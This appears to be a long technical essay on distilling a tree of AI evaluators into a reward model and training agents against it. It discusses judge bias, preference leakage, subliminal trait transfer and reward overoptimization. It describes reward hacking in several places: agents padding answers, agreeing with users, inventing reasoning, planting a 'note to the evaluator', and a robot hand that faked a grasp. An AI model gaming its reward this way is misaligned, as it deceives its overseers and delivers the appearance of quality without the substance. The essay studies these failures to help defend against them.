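Disagreement of this kind is common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic. It also cites a result that, when evaluators' standards differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, a model trained with Bradley–Terry ranks outputs by how often they win rather than by how good they are on average. Suppose 60% of evaluators give design A a 6 and design B a 5, while the other 40% give A a 0 and B a 5. B has the higher average, 5 against 3.6, but the trained model gives A the higher score because A wins 60% of comparisons.

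A reward model can predict the spread of marks as well as the average. The simplest version predicts a mean and a standard deviation and assumes a bell curve. If half the evaluators give a report 1 and half give it 9, the bell curve is centred on 5, a mark nobody gave. Other versions predict a probability for each of several ranges of marks, or a fixed set of percentiles. Wang and colleagues objected that ranges are too coarse and that predicted percentiles can come out in the wrong order. Coarseness matters little for a tree that gives whole marks from 0 to 10, since the model can predict a probability for each of the eleven marks.

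Wang and colleagues' own model starts from a random number and refines it in steps into a possible reward. Repeating this many times gives a set of rewards that can cluster around 1 and 9 with nothing in between. On five standard tests, the model matched or beat a single-score model and a percentile-predicting model trained on the same data from the same base model. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, its predictions formed more separate clusters as the raters disagreed more.

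Comparisons reveal less about disagreement than marks do. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models that predict a mean *m* and a spread *s* for each output, using the share of annotators who preferred it. In a standard model of this kind,

Pr(A preferred to B) = Φ((*m*_A − *m*_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix how far apart the evaluators are.

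Even the full distribution of marks mixes two kinds of disagreement. Suppose half of a report's marks are 3 and half are 7. The evaluators may belong to two camps, or each of them may give a 3 on one day and a 7 on another. If *e* is the evaluator, then

Var(*V*) = E[Var(*V* | *e*)] + Var(E[*V* | *e*]).

The total is 4 in both cases, but it all falls in the last term, the variance between evaluators, when there are two camps, and in the term before, the variance within each evaluator, when evaluators are inconsistent. To tell these cases apart, developers have to ask the same people more than once and train the model to predict each person separately. They can't just drop a few unreliable people, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency varies continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators.

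Models have so far predicted disagreement only moderately well, as measured by the correlation between predicted and actual variance in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026). Their predictions were worse for items that split raters into opposed camps, where an average is most misleading, and they often underestimated the opposition. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), ordinary scores from reward models and AI judges also tracked human ratings notably less well on responses about which people disagreed.

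An agent in training still needs a single number as its reward, so somebody has to decide how to reduce the distribution to one. For the report that half the evaluators mark 1 and half mark 9, the mean is 5, but the mean minus one standard deviation is 1. Using the lower number favors the evaluators who object over those who approve. With a single-score model, the training loss determines how the verdicts are combined, without anyone discussing it.

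### Tracing a verdict back to a helper

Suppose the tree gives a sound research paper a 3. A developer can open the notes and find that the statistics helper gave it a 1 after misreading a table's headings. The person at the root can correct that finding and combine the scores again without repeating the other checks. The developer can also look up every other paper the same helper marked.

If the reward model gives the paper a 3, there are no notes to read. All 20,000 verdicts shaped the parameters that produced the score, so nobody can remove the effect of one helper's mistake. An appeal means running the tree on the paper. If the appeal succeeds, it changes one verdict, but the reward model keeps making the same mistake until someone retrains it.

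Developers can keep some of this information. They can store the helpers' findings next to each verdict, even though the student never reads them. Then, if a helper turns out to be faulty, developers can correct or remove the labels it affected and train the student again. They can also give the student a separate output for each branch of the tree, so that it predicts a 1 for the experiments and a 9 for clarity. Wang and colleagues trained one of their models on data with 19 such attributes, including helpfulness and coherence. With separate outputs, a developer could see which branch lowered the score, but not which table the helper had misread.

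A reasoning judge gives reasons for its verdict, but they may not be what produced it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style. Refuting a reason like that might not change the score.

### Errors the tree makes every time

The reward model learns the tree's consistent errors but not its random ones, and consistent errors can have trivial causes. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge whose instructions included a few example verdicts. When most of the examples were approvals, the judge accepted about 82% of the answers in two datasets, 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect.

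If a helper in the tree had such instructions, its leniency could affect all 20,000 verdicts, and the student would learn it without reading the examples. The held-out verdicts would be just as lenient, so the usual test would not reveal the problem.

### Judges that favour their own imitators

AI judges can also favour text that resembles their own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained a copy of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other.

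The leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own imitator than another judge does. If GPT-4o gives its imitator 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that imitator 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of each judge's excess for its own imitator. The table shows the score for the imitators of GPT-4o and Gemini, with judges more or less closely related to the model that wrote the answers.

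| Relation of the judge to the writer of the answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect is not universal, as the score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. The score also isn't measured against an independent standard of quality, so part of it may reflect legitimate differences in what the judges value. But style clearly matters. In a repeat of the experiment with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic features.

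These agents learned by imitating whole answers. Li and colleagues also trained agents on each large model's choices between two answers, which is closer to training a reward model on verdicts, and leakage was only 5.2%. Such choices evidently pass on less of a judge's style than thousands of pages of its writing do. But Li and colleagues also found that the smallest imitators leaked most, and suggested that small models mainly learn frequent surface features, such as format. This is a reason for caution because developers want small reward models.

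The agent and the helpers in an evaluation tree should therefore be built on different models. Otherwise the verdicts may favour the agent's style from the start, and the reward model will learn to favour it too.

### Values that come from the student's base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on rather than from the tree's verdicts. Developers usually start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and its tendencies fill in whatever the verdicts leave open. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models by scoring every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's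 Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The 20,000 verdicts in the transit example would probably leave much of the base model's influence in place.

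One-word answers are an unusual test, and few training comparisons are likely to have asked evaluators to choose between love and freedom. The bias may be weaker on questions that the verdicts cover well. Developers could test this by training two students on the same verdicts from different base models. Where their scores differ, the verdicts have not fully determined the score.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

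A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, in work first published in 2025. They gave a language model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the animal. A second model trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal.

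Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different initial parameters. Their explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same parameters, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's parameters toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. This suggests building the student on a different base model from the helpers.

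Later results support the rule only in part. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Tang and colleagues ran many more trials on small models and found some transfer in every teacher-student combination, though usually much less between different models. Among students whose preference rose above that of every control, the median rise was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and less than 1 point when they differed in both initial parameters and training data order.

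The rule did not hold when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from the text it wrote. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher built on the student's own base model. Changing the training method may not prevent the transfer either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all of a model's parameters.

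A verdict carries far less information than text or a full set of probabilities, but it may be enough to pass on a judge's trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, told a judge that it loved cats and had it choose between number sequences written by a neutral model. The neutral model favoured cats more after training on these choices and less after training on the reversed choices. The judge's choices depended only on how much likelier each sequence became when the judge was told it loved cats, which isolates the trait far more cleanly than an ordinary verdict would.

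*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that artificial advantage by using the judge's whole score as the reward. The agent wrote numbers or invented words, and the judge, built on the same small model as the agent, had a hidden preference for one animal. The agent picked up the preference in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and one in the middle of the range changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Spelling explains part of the transfer, since judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, or when it was a larger model from either family.

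Other tests used judges that liked rude or harsh answers, and some agents began to describe themselves as ruder or harsher. The agents' implied choices moved by at most one percentage point, but nothing in the training data mentioned rudeness or harshness.

In both experiments the judge's verdicts trained the agent directly. A trait in an evaluation tree would have to pass into the reward model and then into the agent, which neither experiment tested. For a student trained only on verdicts, the risk may be small, but using a different base model from the helpers' is an easy precaution. It probably matters more for a reasoning student that learns to write out the helpers' discussions, because whole discussions can carry much more than scores.

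### A student that rewards length

A student can also find an easy feature that happens to go along with the tree's approval. Suppose developers hold out 1,000 research reports, and 90% of the ones that the tree approved are long:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Tree approved | 450 | 50 |
| Tree rejected | 100 | 400 |

A student that approves every long report and rejects every short one agrees with the tree on 850 of the 1,000 reports, or 85%, without checking a single figure. The test can't expose this because the held-out reports come from the same source as the training data, where length predicts approval equally well. If 90% of the rejected reports had also been long, length would not have predicted approval.

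The student can easily learn to reward length, because length is easy to measure and rewarding it removes much of the loss early in training. Learning to recognise a bad statistical test may take far more examples than the developers have. The remaining 15% of errors push the student to learn more, but perhaps not enough. Developers can find the problem by testing long reports separately, because among those 550 this student would rank an approved report above a rejected one no more often than chance. But they have to suspect length first, and the student may instead be relying on headings, a confident tone or the number of citations.

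Real reward models have such biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that, like AI judges, they favour longer responses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and found that strong reward models and judges were still highly susceptible to several. The judges it tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken, but Subramanian's more recent single-pass judges showed a similar bias towards elaborate responses.

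### Predicting quality or predicting approval

Even a student with no such habit could have learned to predict either how good an output is or how much the evaluators will like it. These predictions agree wherever the evaluators are right, so most of the training data fits both.

Training favours predicting the evaluators' approval even when they are wrong to approve. Suppose a helper confirms that every cited paper exists but never reads it. Of the 20,000 training reports, 600 cite a real paper for the opposite of what it found, and the tree approves them all. A student that had learned the papers' contents could correctly reject these reports, but the loss would count each rejection as a mistake. It would get a lower loss by learning what the helper overlooks and approving the reports. More knowledge and training could therefore make a student better at predicting the tree's mistakes.

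A large enough student with enough verdicts can learn its helpers' systematic mistakes. It may not learn mistakes without any pattern, since it may be simpler to learn what makes a report good than to also learn the blind spots of thirty helpers. Whether the student learns a systematic mistake probably depends on how common the mistake is and how easily the student can recognise the cases where it occurs.

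Hubinger's survey of safety proposals distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether the training objective is a good one, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. If the objective is to predict the tree's verdicts, a student that predicts them perfectly has no inner alignment problem, and the only remaining error is the tree's.

Low distillation error on familiar outputs also doesn't show how the student will score unfamiliar ones. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that a reward model can score any output based on a comparatively small amount of human feedback. A student that predicts quality and one that predicts approval could have identical records so far, yet they might give very different scores to a kind of report that the tree has never judged.

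### More varied data, edited pairs and inspection

Developers can weaken a shortcut by choosing what the tree judges. If they collect long reports from weak agents and short ones from strong agents, length no longer predicts approval and the student has to learn something else. The available evidence concerns related biases. Li and colleagues mixed one model's answers with text from people or other models. Leakage fell as that model's share fell, but they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Christian and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced the base model's influence, while switching to a different source of comparisons made little difference.

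A developer can use edited pairs to target one feature at a time. For example, they can add two pages of harmless repetition to a report and train the student to give both versions the same score, or the padded one a slightly lower score. The developer should base the label on the edit, because the tree itself might prefer the padded version. The same pairs can also be used to test for bias, which *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines as a change in the judge's average score after an edit that preserves the facts and logic of an answer. Leakage fell after Li and colleagues rewrote the answers, which shows that edits can at least partly neutralise a superficial preference.

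Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's tendency to favour models trained on its outputs, using comparisons with human labels. They measured the gap between how often it wrongly favoured these models and how often it wrongly ruled against them. Instructing it to be fair did not help, and asking it to reason first reduced the gap only from 17.8 to 15.6. Adjusting its scores using a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3.

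None of this shows whether a student predicts quality or approval. To test that with an edited pair, developers need an output that the tree misjudges and another source for the right answer. They can plant errors, for example by replacing a real citation with one that contradicts the report, and label the altered report as worse even if the tree approves it. But planted errors can only cover mistakes that the developers thought of.

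Inspecting the student may reveal others. A single-pass reward model takes little compute to run, which let Christian and colleagues score every word in a vocabulary. Researchers can also examine the model's internal computation. *Inside the Unfair Judge* identifies a direction in a judge's internal activity along which scoring bias is concentrated. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a student's acquired traits from the changes in its parameters, without using the training data. Kim and Choi computed in advance how well a judge's preferences aligned with the agent's likely response, and the result predicted which of 12 experiments on rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness would show no transfer.

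Such methods work best when researchers know what they are looking for. Kim and Choi recommend checking a judge against a list of named dispositions, but the list can omit the one that matters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait often raises similar traits in the student too, so a test for a listed trait may pick up signs of a related one that was left out. Discussing a different training scheme, Hubinger thought inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned only a proxy for its objective, but would be unlikely to catch one actively trying to deceive its inspectors.

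## Training the agent against the distilled model

Once developers have a distilled reward model *r*, they train the agent with it as in ordinary RLHF. The agent writes several outputs for each request, such as ten transit designs for one city, and *r* scores each one. The training algorithm makes outputs more likely if they scored above the agent's average for that request and less likely if they scored below it. The updated agent then writes the next batch.

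This training loop doesn't use the tree of evaluators, so if the reward model overrates some kind of design, the agent will produce more of it, and nothing in the loop will correct the mistake.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the agent moves away from its starting point. Let π₀ be the agent before this training and π the agent during it. Training then tries to maximise

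E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *x* is a request, *y* is an output that π writes for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one request, it is the sum over all possible outputs

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

and the objective uses its average over requests. It is zero if the agent has not changed, and it becomes large if the agent often writes things that it used to write very rarely. Suppose 10% of an agent's reports contained a fabricated source before training and 50% do afterwards, with no other change. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), about 0.51 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

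The KL divergence would also be 0.51 if the share of reports with a carefully checked source had risen from 10% to 50%. It measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed, whether for better or worse. Developers use it because the reward model learned from outputs like those of π₀, so its scores are probably most reliable for similar outputs.

The agent that maximises this objective writes each output with a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) e^(*r*/β). Since *r* is the true quality *q* plus an error, the last factor is the product of e^(*q*/β) and e^((*r* − *q*)/β). With β = 1, three extra points of quality make an output about 20 times as common relative to other outputs, and so do three points of error in its favour. A larger β weakens both effects equally, so the penalty can't limit how much the agent exploits errors without also limiting how much it improves.

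### The best of 100 outputs

A reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate the outputs that matter most. This is easiest to see in best-of-*n* selection, where an agent writes *n* outputs and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this method to study the effects of optimising a learned score because it doesn't require training the agent.

Suppose the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score for an output is its quality plus an error that has the same distribution and is independent of quality. The model then picks the better of two random outputs 75% of the time.

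The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so if we choose the highest-scoring of 100 outputs, its score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so the chosen output's quality averages only 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. With a perfect judge, the chosen output's quality would average 2.51.

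Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables. With means of zero, an output with score *s* has an expected quality of

*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The same rule shows how much a better copy of the tree would help. Suppose half of the error variance comes from the tree and half from distillation, and the two errors are independent. The winner's score of 3.55 then consists of 1.77 of quality, 0.89 of tree error and 0.89 of distillation error. If developers removed all the distillation error, the winner's quality would rise to 2.05. To raise it further, to 2.51, they would need a better tree.

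In this example, searching harder widens the gap between score and quality, but quality always rises. The highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs has an average score of 5.45 and an average quality of 2.72. Gao and his coauthors pointed out that a decline in quality must therefore have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution or a reward model that fails on unfamiliar outputs.

### Errors that are rare and very large

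Normally distributed errors are almost never extremely large. Suppose instead that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that raises its score to about 10, such as a note to the evaluator, which some judges resist much better than others. Outputs with the trick have average quality (0), and all the others behave as before. A test on 2,000 outputs would include about two with the trick, too few to noticeably change the measured accuracy. But when one of the *n* outputs contains the trick, it almost always gets the highest score.

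| Outputs to choose from | Chance that at least one has the trick | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Quality rises, peaks and falls back to the average, while the winning score keeps rising. This is overoptimization.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when this happens if the error is independent of quality and quality has an upper limit. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

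- **Normal errors.** Quality keeps improving towards the upper limit as *n* grows.
- **Laplace errors**, whose frequency falls exponentially with their size. Quality improves and then levels off below the limit.
- **Heavy-tailed errors**, whose frequency falls more slowly than exponentially. A very high score eventually reveals nothing about quality, so the winner is no better than a random output.

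Quality starts to fall sooner if large errors are more common. The winner among 100 outputs comes from the top 1% of scores 63% of the time, so errors in the top 1% can lower quality a lot at *n* = 100. Errors confined to the top 0.01% would hardly matter at that *n*. In simulations with *n* up to 512, some heavy-tailed errors produced a decline in every setting, while others, with thinner tails, produced none. The theory predicts an eventual decline for these too, but at a larger *n*, so a reward model that passes a test at *n* = 512 may still fail at *n* = 5,000.

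Errors that depend on quality can be worse. Suppose a reward model scores careful reports consistently but gives careless ones wildly varying scores. The highest scores may then go to careless reports with large positive errors. Gui and colleagues show that in such cases even normally distributed errors can make the best-of-*n* winner worse than a random choice. One of the simulated reward models that caused a decline had ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a related example in which error and quality are linked, and quality falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. Predicting whether quality will fall therefore requires knowing which outputs have the errors, as well as how the errors are distributed.

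### Why the KL penalty may not help

The KL penalty does not always stop an agent from seeking out extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its expected reward without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true quality hardly improves.

If the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*², errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a million. An agent that learns to produce them once in every 100 outputs raises its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original agent. It could instead learn to produce errors above 100,000 once in every 10,000 outputs, up from once in ten billion. The average reward again rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0013 nats, and 99.99% of the outputs are as good or bad as before.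 If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, gaining 10 points of reward from errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that best-of-*n* selection avoids this severe failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. That makes sense, because choosing the best of 100 outputs from the original agent can make any output at most 100 times as common as it was before.

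Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the highest-scoring one they found was so unlikely that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about the most extreme failure. However, the models are now old, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving them.

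Developers can also rule out unlimited gains by limiting the range of the reward. If the tree gives marks from 0 to 10, they can cap the model's score at 10. This keeps enormous errors from dominating the average, but an agent can still earn full marks for ordinary work. In the example with the trick, outputs that use it would still score 10 and win.

### The experiment with a stand-in for the truth

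Gao and his coauthors carried out the experiment closest to training against a distilled reward model. Measuring overoptimization takes a very large number of reliable judgements, which people could supply only at great expense. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of truth and called it the gold model:

1. An agent with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to general instructions.
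2. The gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these choices from 90,000 of the pairs.
4. The agent was then the starting point for optimization against each small model, either by best-of-*n* selection or by reinforcement learning, while the gold model measured the real improvement.

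In evaluation-tree terms, the gold model's judgement is the verdict and the small models are distilled reward models. Tree error is zero by definition, so any fall in the gold score comes from distillation error.

In both methods the small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting agent, and let *a* and *b* be constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score *R*, measured from the starting agent's average, followed these curves:

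- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and all of the improvement is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), and the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so if *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the gold score would peak at about *n* = 1,400.

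Gao and his coauthors chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found that it also held up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but other forms fitted worse.

Gao and colleagues report how several choices affect the result:

- **Size of the reward model.** With the amount of data held constant, larger reward models reached higher peaks and declined less.
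- **Number of comparisons.** Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, while using four times as many did.
- **Size of the agent.** An agent with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization because it started out better. It peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller agent, and the gap between its two scores was about the same.
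- **Optimization method.** Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method says little about the other.
- **KL penalty.** The penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though this may depend on the training settings.

They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. If this holds more widely, developers could compare reward models distilled from the same tree by measuring their held-out loss.

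One of their examples, the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows an error being exploited. With ten candidates, the small model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. With 100, its top answer was a confused description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90, although the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, but the experiment treats its scores as true by definition.

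A real evaluation tree may also be harder to copy than the gold model, which scored in one pass the same text the small models were given. If a tree's verdicts depend on evidence missing from the student's input, quality might peak earlier, and adding more verdicts might not delay the peak much.

### What more verdicts buy

Gao and his coauthors could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

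√min(ln *M*, *K*).

A small *K* prevents the agent from moving far enough to use everything the reward model has learned. Once *K* is large, the comparisons become the limiting factor, and further optimization is likely to exploit errors.

The rule comes from a simplified model in which the qualities of possible responses are independent normal variables and someone has to choose a good response using a limited number of comparisons. The experiments testing it used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each trained reward model selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new requests, and its peak was the highest average gold score it reached. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no added noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels had been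 flipped at random, with the chance of a flip proportional to how close the two responses were.

Additional verdicts therefore bring rapidly diminishing returns. If the improvement is proportional to √ln *M*, going from 20,000 verdicts to 2,000,000 would raise it by only about 21%, and in the transit example would cost an additional $29.7 million.

The theory also suggests a KL limit of about ln(*pM*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. With 20,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, the limit would be 5.3 nats, roughly the KL from picking the best of 540 outputs. Nobody knows *p* for a real task, so the formula is more useful as a warning that the limit grows slowly with more comparisons than as a way to set it for a training run.

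The exact form of the rule is less certain than the slow growth, because a curve proportional to ln *M* fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiment added comparisons by adding requests, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two requests. Part of the benefit probably came from the variety of requests rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train an agent by reinforcement learning.

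Other work suggests that a decline is common but not inevitable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, as judged by GPT-4's preferences, so the problem remains without a separate reward model. But Gui and his coauthors tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 responses. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of outputs were at least as good as average.

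The six exceptions were all in programming. Choosing the best of 32 programs with one 7-billion-parameter reward model lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random. A reward model with 340 billion parameters lowered it by 8 points, so size alone did not prevent the decline. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on *n* would help almost as well as the tail measure did, so a standard test would have given some warning. But choosing from 32 outputs applies less optimization pressure than a long training run, and the other 59 combinations might decline under more pressure.

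### How agents exploit learned judges

An agent that exploits a judge's errors usually does so through ordinary-looking changes in its writing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes longer answers, agreement with the user and fabricated reasoning as strategies that work together. A report can repeat the user's opinion, support it with invented calculations and be twice as long as necessary, and each change may add a little to the score.

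Length is the best-documented case. Gao and his coauthors observed agents that wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. They suggest that a reward model that uses length as a shortcut for judging quality keeps rewarding length beyond the range in its training data, where longer answers are no longer better.

Correcting for length may not solve the problem. In the 2024 experiments on direct alignment, a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models in those experiments also relied more on simple features such as length, which is another reason to be cautious about small reward models.

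Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, a remedy listed in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier example, where the tree and distillation each contributed half of the error variance, averaging the scores of four models with independent distillation errors would raise the quality of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 1.97. Real models trained on the same verdicts share many of their distillation errors, so the gain would be smaller, and averaging would not reduce the tree's errors, which all the models would share.

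An agent can also exploit the evaluators' own mistakes. Gao and his coauthors describe a simulated robot hand from early work on learning from human feedback. It learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the people watching approved. A reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have rewarded the same trick.

### Using the evaluator as the reward

Developers can avoid distillation error by having the evaluator score every output during training. A full tree costs 15 dollars a verdict, which is too expensive for this, but a single AI judge may be affordable.

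*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of two ways to train agents to summarise Reddit posts. In the standard version, a language model compared pairs of summaries and a reward model learned to predict its choices. The paper describes this step as a form of distillation. In the direct version, the language model rated each new summary from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

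With evaluators of the same size, people preferred the directly trained agent's summaries 60% of the time. One reason to expect this, according to Lee and his coauthors, is that a reward model learns from the starting agent's outputs and becomes stale as the agent changes, whereas a general language model doesn't depend on the starting agent. The experiment does not separate staleness from other distillation errors, or from the effect of using comparisons in one version and ratings in the other.

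A better evaluator can make up for some of the loss. When a much larger language model supplied the comparisons for the reward model, people preferred the resulting agent's summaries to those of an agent trained only by imitation 71% of the time, compared with 68% when the small evaluator supplied them. They preferred the summaries of an agent trained on the small evaluator's direct ratings 74% of the time. Lee and colleagues did not compare this agent with the one trained using the larger model, so the difference between 74% and 71% is little evidence that either is better. The results do suggest that distilling a better judge and using a weaker one directly can give similar results.

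*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also trains agents on an AI model's numerical ratings of new outputs, and argues that these ratings carry more information than choices between two outputs.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment on Chinese greetings, the direct judge trained the best agent but was rather lenient. It accepted about 27% of the unpopular greetings in the test set, while the panel accepted about 13%. An agent trained against a lenient judge might learn to write bad greetings that pass. Comparing the judge's ratings with those of human experts gives a rough check. On common occasions, training raised the share of greetings that the judge accepted from 56.0% to 96.6%, a gain of 40.6 points, while the experts' ratings showed a gain of 37.4 points. On ordinary requests, the gain was 40.6 points by the judge's ratings and 38.6 by the experts'. More than nine tenths of the improvement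 in the judge's ratings was therefore real by the experts' standard.

The pass-or-fail reward may have helped to keep exploitation low. The training algorithm compares greetings written for the same request, so a group in which every greeting passes provides no training signal. If 96.6% of greetings pass independently, about three quarters of groups of eight provide no signal, which leaves little pressure on the agent to change further. A reward model that gives continuous scores always rates some greetings above others, so training can keep pushing the agent toward differences that no person would notice or care about.

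The cost of direct judging depends on the judge. At the prices in Subramanian's test of picking one response out of 16, having GPT-5.6 reason about all 2,000,000 outputs of the example run would cost about $10,000. A single-pass judge with one reference answer per request would cost about $600. Transit designs would cost more to judge because they are much longer than those responses. But even at ten times the price, one reasoning model would cost about $100,000, compared with $300,000 for 20,000 verdicts from the tree.

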